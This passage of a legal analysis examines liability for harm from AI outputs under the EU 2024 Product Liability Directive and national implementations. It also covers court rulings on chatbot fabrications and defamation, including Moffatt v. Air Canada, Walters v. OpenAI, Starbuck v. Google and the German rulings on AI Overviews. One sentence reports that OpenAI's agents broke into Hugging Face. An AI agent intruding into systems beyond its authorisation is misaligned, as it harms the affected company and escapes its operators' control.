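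A manufacturer can normally also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after launch. That defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Under Recital 51, the 2024 Directive creates no duty to supply updates, but in practice a provider that can fix a dangerous fault and does not will have trouble finding a defence.

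Article 15 bars companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person, so the $100 caps and "as is" clauses have no effect on these claims. Courts can still reduce the award for the injured person's own fault, but not for a third party's. If a provider's program and a careless doctor both miss a tumour, the provider must pay the patient in full and may then try to recover a share from the doctor.

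### Getting hold of the error rate

The claimant must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, and the patients with artificial hips failed to prove the defect. Articles 9 and 10 help claimants in two ways.

A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the documents. According to recital 42, the evidence can include new documents that the defendant creates by compiling or classifying evidence it already has.

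Suppose a phone app checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a skin cancer, and its provider advertises that it finds 90% of cases. Out of 1,000 melanomas, the app misses 56 of the 800 on lighter skin (7%) and 44 of the 200 on darker skin (22%), so the advertised figure is accurate. A woman with dark skin whose melanoma the app missed would learn far more from a table of misses by skin tone than from the advertised figure, and a court could order the provider to make that table if it holds the test results. It is more doubtful that a court could make the provider run a test it never ran, because that would mean creating new evidence rather than compiling existing evidence.

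The German government expects about 1,000 such orders a year and estimates that each will take a company 40 minutes. Forty minutes seems far too low for a provider that has to sort its test results by patient group.

The second kind of help is a set of presumptions that the defendant can rebut. A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm. The Directive's example of a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An insulin pump that delivers a day's dose at once also qualifies, but one melanoma missed by a detection app does not, since an app that finds 90% of cases will miss some even when it is working normally.

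If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties, for instance because she would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once she shows that they are likely. Recital 48 contrasts this with the high degree of probability that national courts often require. Suppose a more cautious setting for darker skin would have caught 30 of the 44 missed melanomas, and the app has deleted her photograph, so nobody can check whether hers was among them. The chance that it was is about 68%, which should count as likely. Without the presumption, a court that normally demands near certainty would reject her claim.

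### Horseradish and the gap for false statements

Under Recital 13, information is not "to be considered a product", so product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books and media files. This exception could rule out many liability claims involving chatbots.

The idea has a precedent in *Krone-Verlag* (2021), a decision of the EU Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had printed a column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader kept it on for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher for 4,400 euros. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was a service and the printed paper was only its medium, so the mistake was not a characteristic of the paper itself.

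Like the American case about the mushroom guide, this ruling seems at first to cover a chatbot that gives bad advice. The EU's legislators wrote recital 13 after the ruling, and anyone defending a chatbot company will argue that the legislators meant to keep its result.

There are good arguments that the exception does not cover a chatbot's wrong answers. The horseradish mistake came from a columnist and was unrelated to the paper and ink. A chatbot's wrong answer comes from the program itself, so a tendency to get doses wrong is one of the software's own characteristics. The exception also appears only in a recital, and the Court does not let recitals override a directive's articles. The German bill likewise puts it only in the official reasons, not in the statute.

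The recitals do not apply the exception for information consistently either. Recital 17 treats the live traffic data in a navigation system as a component of the product, although traffic data is clearly information. A diagnostic program's only output is a statement about the patient, so if the 2024 Directive excluded every false statement, it would exclude most medical software. Yet recital 48 discusses innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of complex claims. The exception is best read as covering only what a person wrote and the software merely stores or displays. Until the Court rules on it, a provider can argue for a broader reading in every case.

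### A missed tumour, a harmful dose and a wrong tax return

The woman with the missed melanoma has a covered injury if the delay made her illness worse, and the app is clearly a product. The harder part is proving that the app was defective. If it missed 10% of melanomas in every group and no program did better, she would probably lose. The gap between 7% and 22% gives her a much stronger case, because the provider knew or could have learned of it, and could have used the cautious setting or told people with darker skin to see a doctor. She must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product's launch, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

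The harmful dose is a harder case. A parent asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The answer should be 180 milligrams, but the chatbot gives 1,800, and several such doses damage the child's liver. The directive covers the injury, but the provider will argue that the answer is information rather than a product, and that its terms warn users not to rely on it for medical advice. If the court rejects the first argument, the second is weak, because parents foreseeably ask such questions and recital 31 limits what a warning can do. A tenfold error in a simple multiplication may even count as an obvious malfunction.

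The parent's carelessness would probably not reduce the child's compensation. Article 13 counts only the fault of the injured person and of people for whom that person is responsible, and a small child is not responsible for a parent. An adult who took the dose themselves could lose part of their compensation.

If the same model had sent the same wrong number straight to an infusion pump, the information argument would no longer apply. The provider's liability would depend on whether a person or a machine acted on the answer, even though the error and its rate would be identical.

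The wrong tax advice is the easiest of the three. Suppose someone follows a chatbot's advice, claims a deduction that does not exist and owes 6,000 euros in back tax and penalties. Recital 24 excludes purely financial loss, so a claim under the directive fails regardless of how often the chatbot errs or how easily the provider could have prevented the error. The user can still claim under the contract, which may yield little more than a price reduction, or under national law on careless conduct, which varies by country. French law compensates financial loss caused by fault quite freely, whereas the main negligence provision in German law does not cover it.

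### What the member states have done

When Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues last updated *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) in August 2026, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted national laws implementing the directive, and eight other states had published bills. Germany's parliament has since passed its new act, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky.

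Austria is late in implementing the 2024 Directive. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October and took comments until 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill as of 4 December. Because directives do not bind private companies directly, from 9 December an Austrian injured by software will have to rely on the 1988 act until a new one replaces it, though the courts must interpret the old act in line with the Directive as far as the act's wording allows.

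| State | Stage | How it uses its options |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia, Hungary | Adopted | Keep the state-of-knowledge defence |
| Germany | Published in October 2026 | Bill kept the defence and left most medicines to a separate law |
| Cyprus, Czech Republic, Netherlands, Sweden | Bill by August 2026 | Keep the defence |
| Slovakia | Bill by August 2026 | Keeps the defence; no special protection for small software suppliers |
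| Denmark | Bill by August 2026 | Keeps the defence; distributors liable unless they disprove negligence |
| Finland | Bill by August 2026 | No state-of-knowledge defence |

Article 18 allows Finland to go without the defence for undiscoverable defects. States can keep existing rules that make companies liable for such defects, and can add new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. This makes little difference to known error rates, which the defence does not cover.

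The rules on evidence may matter more. The Danish bill lets courts order a company to create new documents from information it holds, while the Finnish bill limits orders to how existing evidence is presented. Under these drafts, the woman with the missed melanoma could get her table of misses by skin tone in Denmark but perhaps not in Finland, where she would have to compile it herself from the provider's existing records.

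The small software suppliers in the table are component makers. Under Article 12, a larger manufacturer can agree not to reclaim damages from a small firm whose defective program it built into its product. The Slovak and German bills both left this rule out. The German government thought ordinary contract law already allowed such agreements.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned to address some of the remaining gaps with a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022 together with its proposal for the 2024 Directive. The second law would have covered fault-based claims under national law against both providers and deployers. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, they would also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused a system to produce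 a harmful output or fail to produce an output.

The proposal would have created no new kind of liability. It might have helped the person with the tax bill show that a provider's carelessness caused the wrong advice, but only in a country that compensates financial loss and only after the carelessness had been proved.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the national governments. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

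Members of the European Parliament took up the argument again on 22 October 2026, in a debate about a global framework for AI that split the parties supporting the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house, arguing that nobody calls the charger innovative and that its manufacturer pays. She wants an act that also covers AI testing and development.

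Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, answered that Europe already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, the EU's law on the safety of AI systems, and needs less regulation. She had led Parliament's work on amendments that cut back the act and delayed a core part of it.

The AI Act is mainly about preventing harm and leaves compensation for victims to liability law. It can help victims indirectly, since breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption of defect, but only once the rule is in force.

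The 2024 Directive already treats software that injures somebody much like the charger, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. The stronger case for a new act rests on what the comparison leaves out: false statements, purely financial loss, careless deployers, harm to companies and harm during testing. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during the summer. Hugging Face could not claim under the Directive, which compensates only natural persons. A developer also has a complete defence if it has neither launched a model nor put it into service in the EU.

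In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei raised the problem of how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and sell an AI system. The 2024 Directive addresses this for injuries by letting the victim claim the whole sum from any manufacturer involved. Somebody who has only lost money still has to prove which of those companies was careless.

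## What have courts decided about fabricated AI outputs?

The 2024 Directive compensates people for injuries, but not for losses from being misinformed about a refund policy or falsely accused. Most of the first judgments on fabricated outputs concern losses of this kind, and judges decided them under older rules on careless statements, misleading advertising and defamation. Some claimants had relied on a chatbot's answer to their question, while others discovered that an AI system had generated false statements about them for other people to read.

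### People who relied on an answer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduced fare six days later. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused a refund.

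*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in which Moffatt claimed C$880 over information from the airline's chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless false statements on which somebody reasonably relies. He rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a disclaimer would have helped.

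He awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (Rivers put the price of the two tickets at C$1,630.36, but the fares he lists add up to C$1,640.36, so a slip in a decision about a chatbot's mistake cost Moffatt C$10.)

Formally, Rivers judged whether the airline had taken enough care, but he had no evidence of how the chatbot worked, how Air Canada had tested it or how often it was wrong. One answer that contradicted the airline's own page was enough for him to find against it. An airline that had tried its chatbot on 1,000 refund questions and found one mistake would have had a much better defence under the same rule. The decision does not bind any other court. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may have been an outdated script rather than a fabrication by a language model.

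Moffatt's damages were for misrepresentation, though many people describe the case as one in which a company had to honour a rule that its chatbot invented. The sum was what Moffatt would have received if the airline had honoured the rule. But damages for misrepresentation put claimants where they would have been without the false statement, which is often worth less than the promise. If a chatbot wrongly offers a free upgrade worth C$2,000 to somebody who would have bought the ticket anyway, they would get C$2,000 if the promise were enforced but nothing for misrepresentation.

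In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided a similar case on 12 May 2026. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments. Its two directors are doctors, but neither has qualified as a specialist. When someone asked the chatbot on the practice's website whether the directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it answered yes. In reply to two further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. The first two answers each ended with an offer to book an appointment.

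The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia complained a week later. The practice switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist. Such disputes in Germany usually end with the company signing an undertaking, a promise to pay a penalty if it repeats the conduct. The practice refused to sign one, so the association sued under the law against misleading advertising. It won an injunction against the three false titles, backed by fines of up to €250,000, and €260 for its warning letter. The association did not have to find a patient who had believed the chatbot or lost money.

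The practice argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the contractor had trained it only on accurate text from the practice's website. The judges replied that the chatbot was a technical tool the practice had chosen to use and could control. California passed a statute, AB 316, to bar defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, while the German judges reached the same result under existing law. An advertiser is liable for its own misleading statements even if it was not careless, so it did not matter whether anybody could have foreseen the chatbot's answers.

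The judges added that the practice would also have lost under a duty of care, because patients considering surgery obviously ask about qualifications and the practice had fixed the chatbot with little effort. The first reason is convincing. A clinic can't foresee every question, but it can list the 20 that matter most to patients and test the chatbot on them before launch. The second reason is weaker than the judges thought, because a filter is easy to add once someone knows which word to block.

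In June, the German judgment was not final, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, according to the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper reads the Canadian and German rulings together as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

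That may hold for a business whose chatbot answers questions about the business itself, because the business knows the right answers. China's Hangzhou Internet Court took a quite different approach to the provider of a general-purpose chatbot, which takes questions on any subject, and dismissed a user's claim in December 2025. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the legal newspaper 浙江法治报 on the country's first suit over an AI hallucination.

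In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved wrong. Liang then pasted in details from the university's website. The chatbot's next answer acknowledged the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

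The judges held that the chatbot's offer to pay 100,000 yuan for a mistake about a campus the company did not run was not binding on anyone. An AI system is not a legal person, the company had not used it to make promises, and Liang had no reasonable ground for trusting a randomly generated one. By contrast, Air Canada's customer had good reason to believe the airline's chatbot, because it described the airline's own fares on the page where the airline sells them.

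The judges also classed the chatbot as a service. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an English account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explains that Liang therefore had to prove fault. The court reasoned that chatbots have no specific purpose and no workable standard for inspecting their quality, that their information is not normally highly dangerous, that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control it, and that strict liability might hold back the industry. In *Garcia*, by contrast, the Florida judge treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design.

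The second reason is weak because Chinese law has separate rules for highly dangerous activities, and ordinary products such as kettles are subject to strict liability without being highly dangerous. The first doesn't account for testers' ability to measure how often a chatbot is wrong on a given kind of question. One of the court's judges argued in 浙江法治报 that each output is a unique response that nobody can fully reproduce. That is true of a single answer, but the error rate is much easier to reproduce.

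Liang complained of purely financial loss, so the outcome depended on whether the provider had broken a duty. The judges described three duties. A provider must strictly screen out illegal content. It must tell users prominently that answers may be inaccurate, and also warn them specifically when a question affects major interests. It must also use the accuracy measures common in its industry. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained that the first is a duty to achieve a result, while accuracy requires only reasonable efforts.

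This provider had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and its chatbot looked up documents before answering. The judges found no fault, no proven loss, and no sign that the false campus had influenced Liang's application. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that neither side appealed. The outcome might differ for a chatbot that offers medical or psychological help, because the court expects more of providers in those fields, according to CTILS.

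Suits over bad professional advice may test that point in the United States. The Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT for his delay in seeing a doctor alleges serious physical harm, which Liang could not. In another suit, filed in March 2026, the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and that the insurer had to pay lawyers to answer her filings. It accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. So far these are only allegations. The insurer's suit is unusual because the plaintiff is not the person who took the advice.

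### People the answer was about

In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, who hosts radio programmes about gun rights, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl doubted the claim, established within 90 minutes that it was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 the trial court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, for three independent reasons.

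The first concerned the output's meaning. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's view that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have read the output as stating "actual facts" without checking it. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things and that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that the result rewards companies for being open about their products' flaws.

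The court's second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would make false statements. The court answered that this would make a provider liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that the court also counted the warnings as evidence of care. The court also held that Walters was a public figure and could not show knowing or reckless falsehood.

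The third reason was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he could not receive punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction.

Goldman calls the case so weak that it teaches little, and warns that if disclaimers alone can defeat a defamation claim, such suits are pointless. The decision can be read more narrowly, because Riehl had several reasons besides the warnings to doubt the summary, and a reader without them might well have believed it. The ruling on fault applies more widely. A company is not negligent just because it knows its product has an error rate, but a claimant who could show that an easy precaution would have prevented many false accusations would have the evidence that Walters lacked.

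Robert Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, has stronger allegations. According to the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), he first complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He complained again in February 2024, and his complaints reached Google's legal department in July and August 2025. He is suing over 22 later outputs, from 14 August to 17 October 2025. They include false accounts of sexual assaults, a criminal record, a shooting and a nonexistent ex-wife, and he alleges that the sources they cited were also invented.

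Google asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the outputs, had not alleged knowing or reckless falsehood, and had not alleged a loss. Judge Adams refused on 24 July 2026. She did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can.

At this stage a Delaware judge accepts the allegations and asks only whether the plaintiff could succeed. Starbuck relied partly on a statement by Google's chatbot that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could hardly call the chatbot unreliable and then believe it on this point. Adams thought the chatbot might conceivably be right. The number is very poor evidence because a chatbot normally cannot count what it has told other users, and Starbuck will need something better at trial. He also says two people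 asked him about the false claims, and he may have to identify those people.

The warnings did not help Google at this stage because the complaint did not mention them and the court had no record of which users had seen which notice. Adams left the effect of the warnings for later. She also noted that the Georgia court had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence, and that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

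The earlier complaints matter more because they identify a specific victim. If an AI system describes two million people and generates a damaging falsehood about one in 10,000, its provider can predict about 200 victims but cannot name them. If the provider leaves the system generating similar accusations about someone who has complained, it must answer for more than a general error rate. Adams accepted that Starbuck's letters might show that the people responsible at Google knew of the falsehoods and did nothing. Starbuck must still prove that by clear and convincing evidence, and it is hard to say whose state of mind counts when no employee wrote the statement.

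Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, may have better proof of loss. It sued Google in 2025 for at least $110 million, alleging that customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Google moved the case to federal court, which sent it back to the state courts, and by the end of 2025 no court had ruled on the merits. A business that is not a public figure would probably have to prove only negligence.

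### The German rulings on AI Overviews

A German publishing group obtained a remedy much faster. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") alongside the name of the group's shop. The AI Overview for that search began "Yes" and described the group as known for dubious practices. It also connected the group with unrelated companies, and one of its linked sources was a law firm's warning about a different business. The publishers complained on 2 February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. Google asked for more information on 24 February.

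On 28 May the Munich Regional Court granted an interim injunction against Google in LG München I (2026). Under German law, a search engine normally has to act only after it learns of an obvious violation, because it merely points to other people's pages. The judges refused to extend this protection to Google's AI-generated summary because Google's system had written its own text, arranged it under its own headings and added claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could also compare the summary with those pages without contacting their authors. For the same reasons, the judges denied Google the protection that EU law gives to companies that only host other people's content.

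They pointed out that the search-engine rule could leave some victims with nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because those owners had not made the false claims. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, a victim whose case needed some investigation might not be able to sue Google either.

Google argued that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people are not excused for a statement just because others can check it. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The summary made sense on its own, and the judges found no hint in it that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

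Under that finding, a visible warning such as "AI responses may include mistakes" could still affect liability, but probably not much, because the judges' main point was that a reader's ability to check does not remove liability. Checking also may not show whether a summary is accurate, since in Oumi's test the cited pages often did not fully support Google's summaries.

The injunction covers eight false claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awards no damages. The judges refused to ban a statement that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true. They also refused to ban a claim that the group sold subscriptions dishonestly, saying neither summary contained it. The first summary, reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words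 but applies them to "a known scheme".

Google had already stopped showing the two summaries, and a later version told readers not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. The judges still saw a risk of repetition because Google had not signed an undertaking and could not rule out that its system would generate the claims again.

In June 2026 a Berlin court took the opposite view, treating an AI Overview as only a new form of search result, so a provider could claim the lighter duties of a search engine. The disagreement may last for some time, because parties can appeal interim rulings like the one from Munich to a higher regional court but not to the Federal Court of Justice. That court will get the question only if somebody brings ordinary proceedings.

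### The single statement or the provider's care

| Case | Who sued | Result and stage | What the judges examined | Weight of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | User | C$812.02; decided February 2024 | Care in form, one answer in practice | No contract terms in evidence |
| Hamm | Consumer association | Injunction; appeal allowed | The statements | Rejected the idea that users know to check |
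| Hangzhou | User | Dismissed; final | The provider's care | Helped to show care |
| *Walters* | Person described | Dismissed before trial | Meaning, care and loss | Helped on meaning and care |
| *Starbuck* | Person described | Continues after a motion to dismiss | Whether the allegations could succeed | Left for later |
| Munich | Companies described | Interim injunction | The statements | Rejected the idea that users know to check |

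The remedy sought explains much of the difference between these rulings. The German claimants asked for injunctions against particular statements, and such injunctions do not depend on fault. A provider therefore cannot defend itself by showing that the error was unavoidable or that its system is accurate overall. Liang and Walters sought compensation, and their judges asked whether the provider had been careful. Moffatt also sought compensation, but from a business that could have looked up the right answer in its own rules.

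An injunction is a small burden for a provider that can suppress the statement. A filter for one word was enough for the cosmetic practice. It is harder to stop a language model from repeating an accusation in new words, and German courts usually extend an injunction to statements with the same core meaning. But they can fine a company only if it was at fault, for example because it did not take reasonable steps to comply. The provider's care therefore matters when the claimant tries to enforce the injunction, although it was irrelevant when the court granted it.

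None of these judges calculated an error rate. The Georgia court came closest when it held that known fallibility is not negligence, but it had evidence of OpenAI's efforts and not of what further precautions would have cost. Until a claimant brings evidence of those costs, courts that require fault will mostly compare a provider with the rest of its industry. Goldman points out that this comparison favours OpenAI, which largely sets the industry's standard.

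The people described bear most of the harm from the remaining errors, at least until they complain. Each of the 200 victims in the example has to discover the falsehood, find the right form and persist with the complaint. Many will never learn why a customer or an employer chose somebody else, because each user sees the output privately and the provider holds the records.

### What a warning is worth

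Warnings can help a provider against a user's claim because they make it less reasonable to rely on an answer and are evidence that the provider took care. Both arguments depend on the setting. A notice in a general-purpose chatbot is useful to Liang when he asks about universities. An airline that put the same notice under its own refund policy would be telling customers that it might not know its own rules, and few judges would expect them to phone and check.

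The German judges went further, reasoning that companies would not offer these tools if users distrusted them. That inference is too hasty, because a summary can save time even for people who check it, since confirming a fact takes less time than finding it. But many people do not check, and a provider that advertises quick and reliable answers can hardly argue that no sensible person believes them.

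A warning that AI makes mistakes is a weaker defence when the person suing is the one the output describes, because a statement can do harm even if nobody fully believes it. Suppose a homeowner has quotes of $20,000 and $20,500 for solar panels, and an AI summary states that the cheaper installer is being sued for fraud. The homeowner knows that AI makes mistakes and gives the claim only a 20% chance of being true. If a dishonest installer would cost them $5,000, the expected loss is $1,000, which is more than the $500 they would save, so they sensibly choose the more expensive firm. The cheaper installer loses the job even though the homeowner took the warning into account.

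The approach in *Walters* does not account for readers who have no reason to check an output. Under that approach, a court considers whether a reasonable reader would have treated the output as fact before checking it. Riehl was a journalist who had to check before he could publish, but a homeowner can go to another business instead of verifying a claim about a stranger.

### Injured people who never accepted the terms

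Walters, Starbuck and the German publishers sued over what AI outputs said about them, not as users who had relied on an answer. No court in these cases suggested that a reader's contract with the provider could take away the plaintiffs' claims. The contract's terms matter only as evidence of what the reader knew and how careful the provider was.

People who sue over what an AI system says about them may have to arbitrate if they are also users of the company's services. In 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent Jeffery Battle's defamation claim against Microsoft to arbitration because the terms of his Microsoft account required it. Battle, an aerospace educator, complained that Bing's AI summary had confused him with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name. When a company has a billion or more account holders, many of the people its AI system describes will have agreed to its terms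 for some other reason, such as email. An arbitration clause would be much harder to enforce against a consumer in the EU or the UK.
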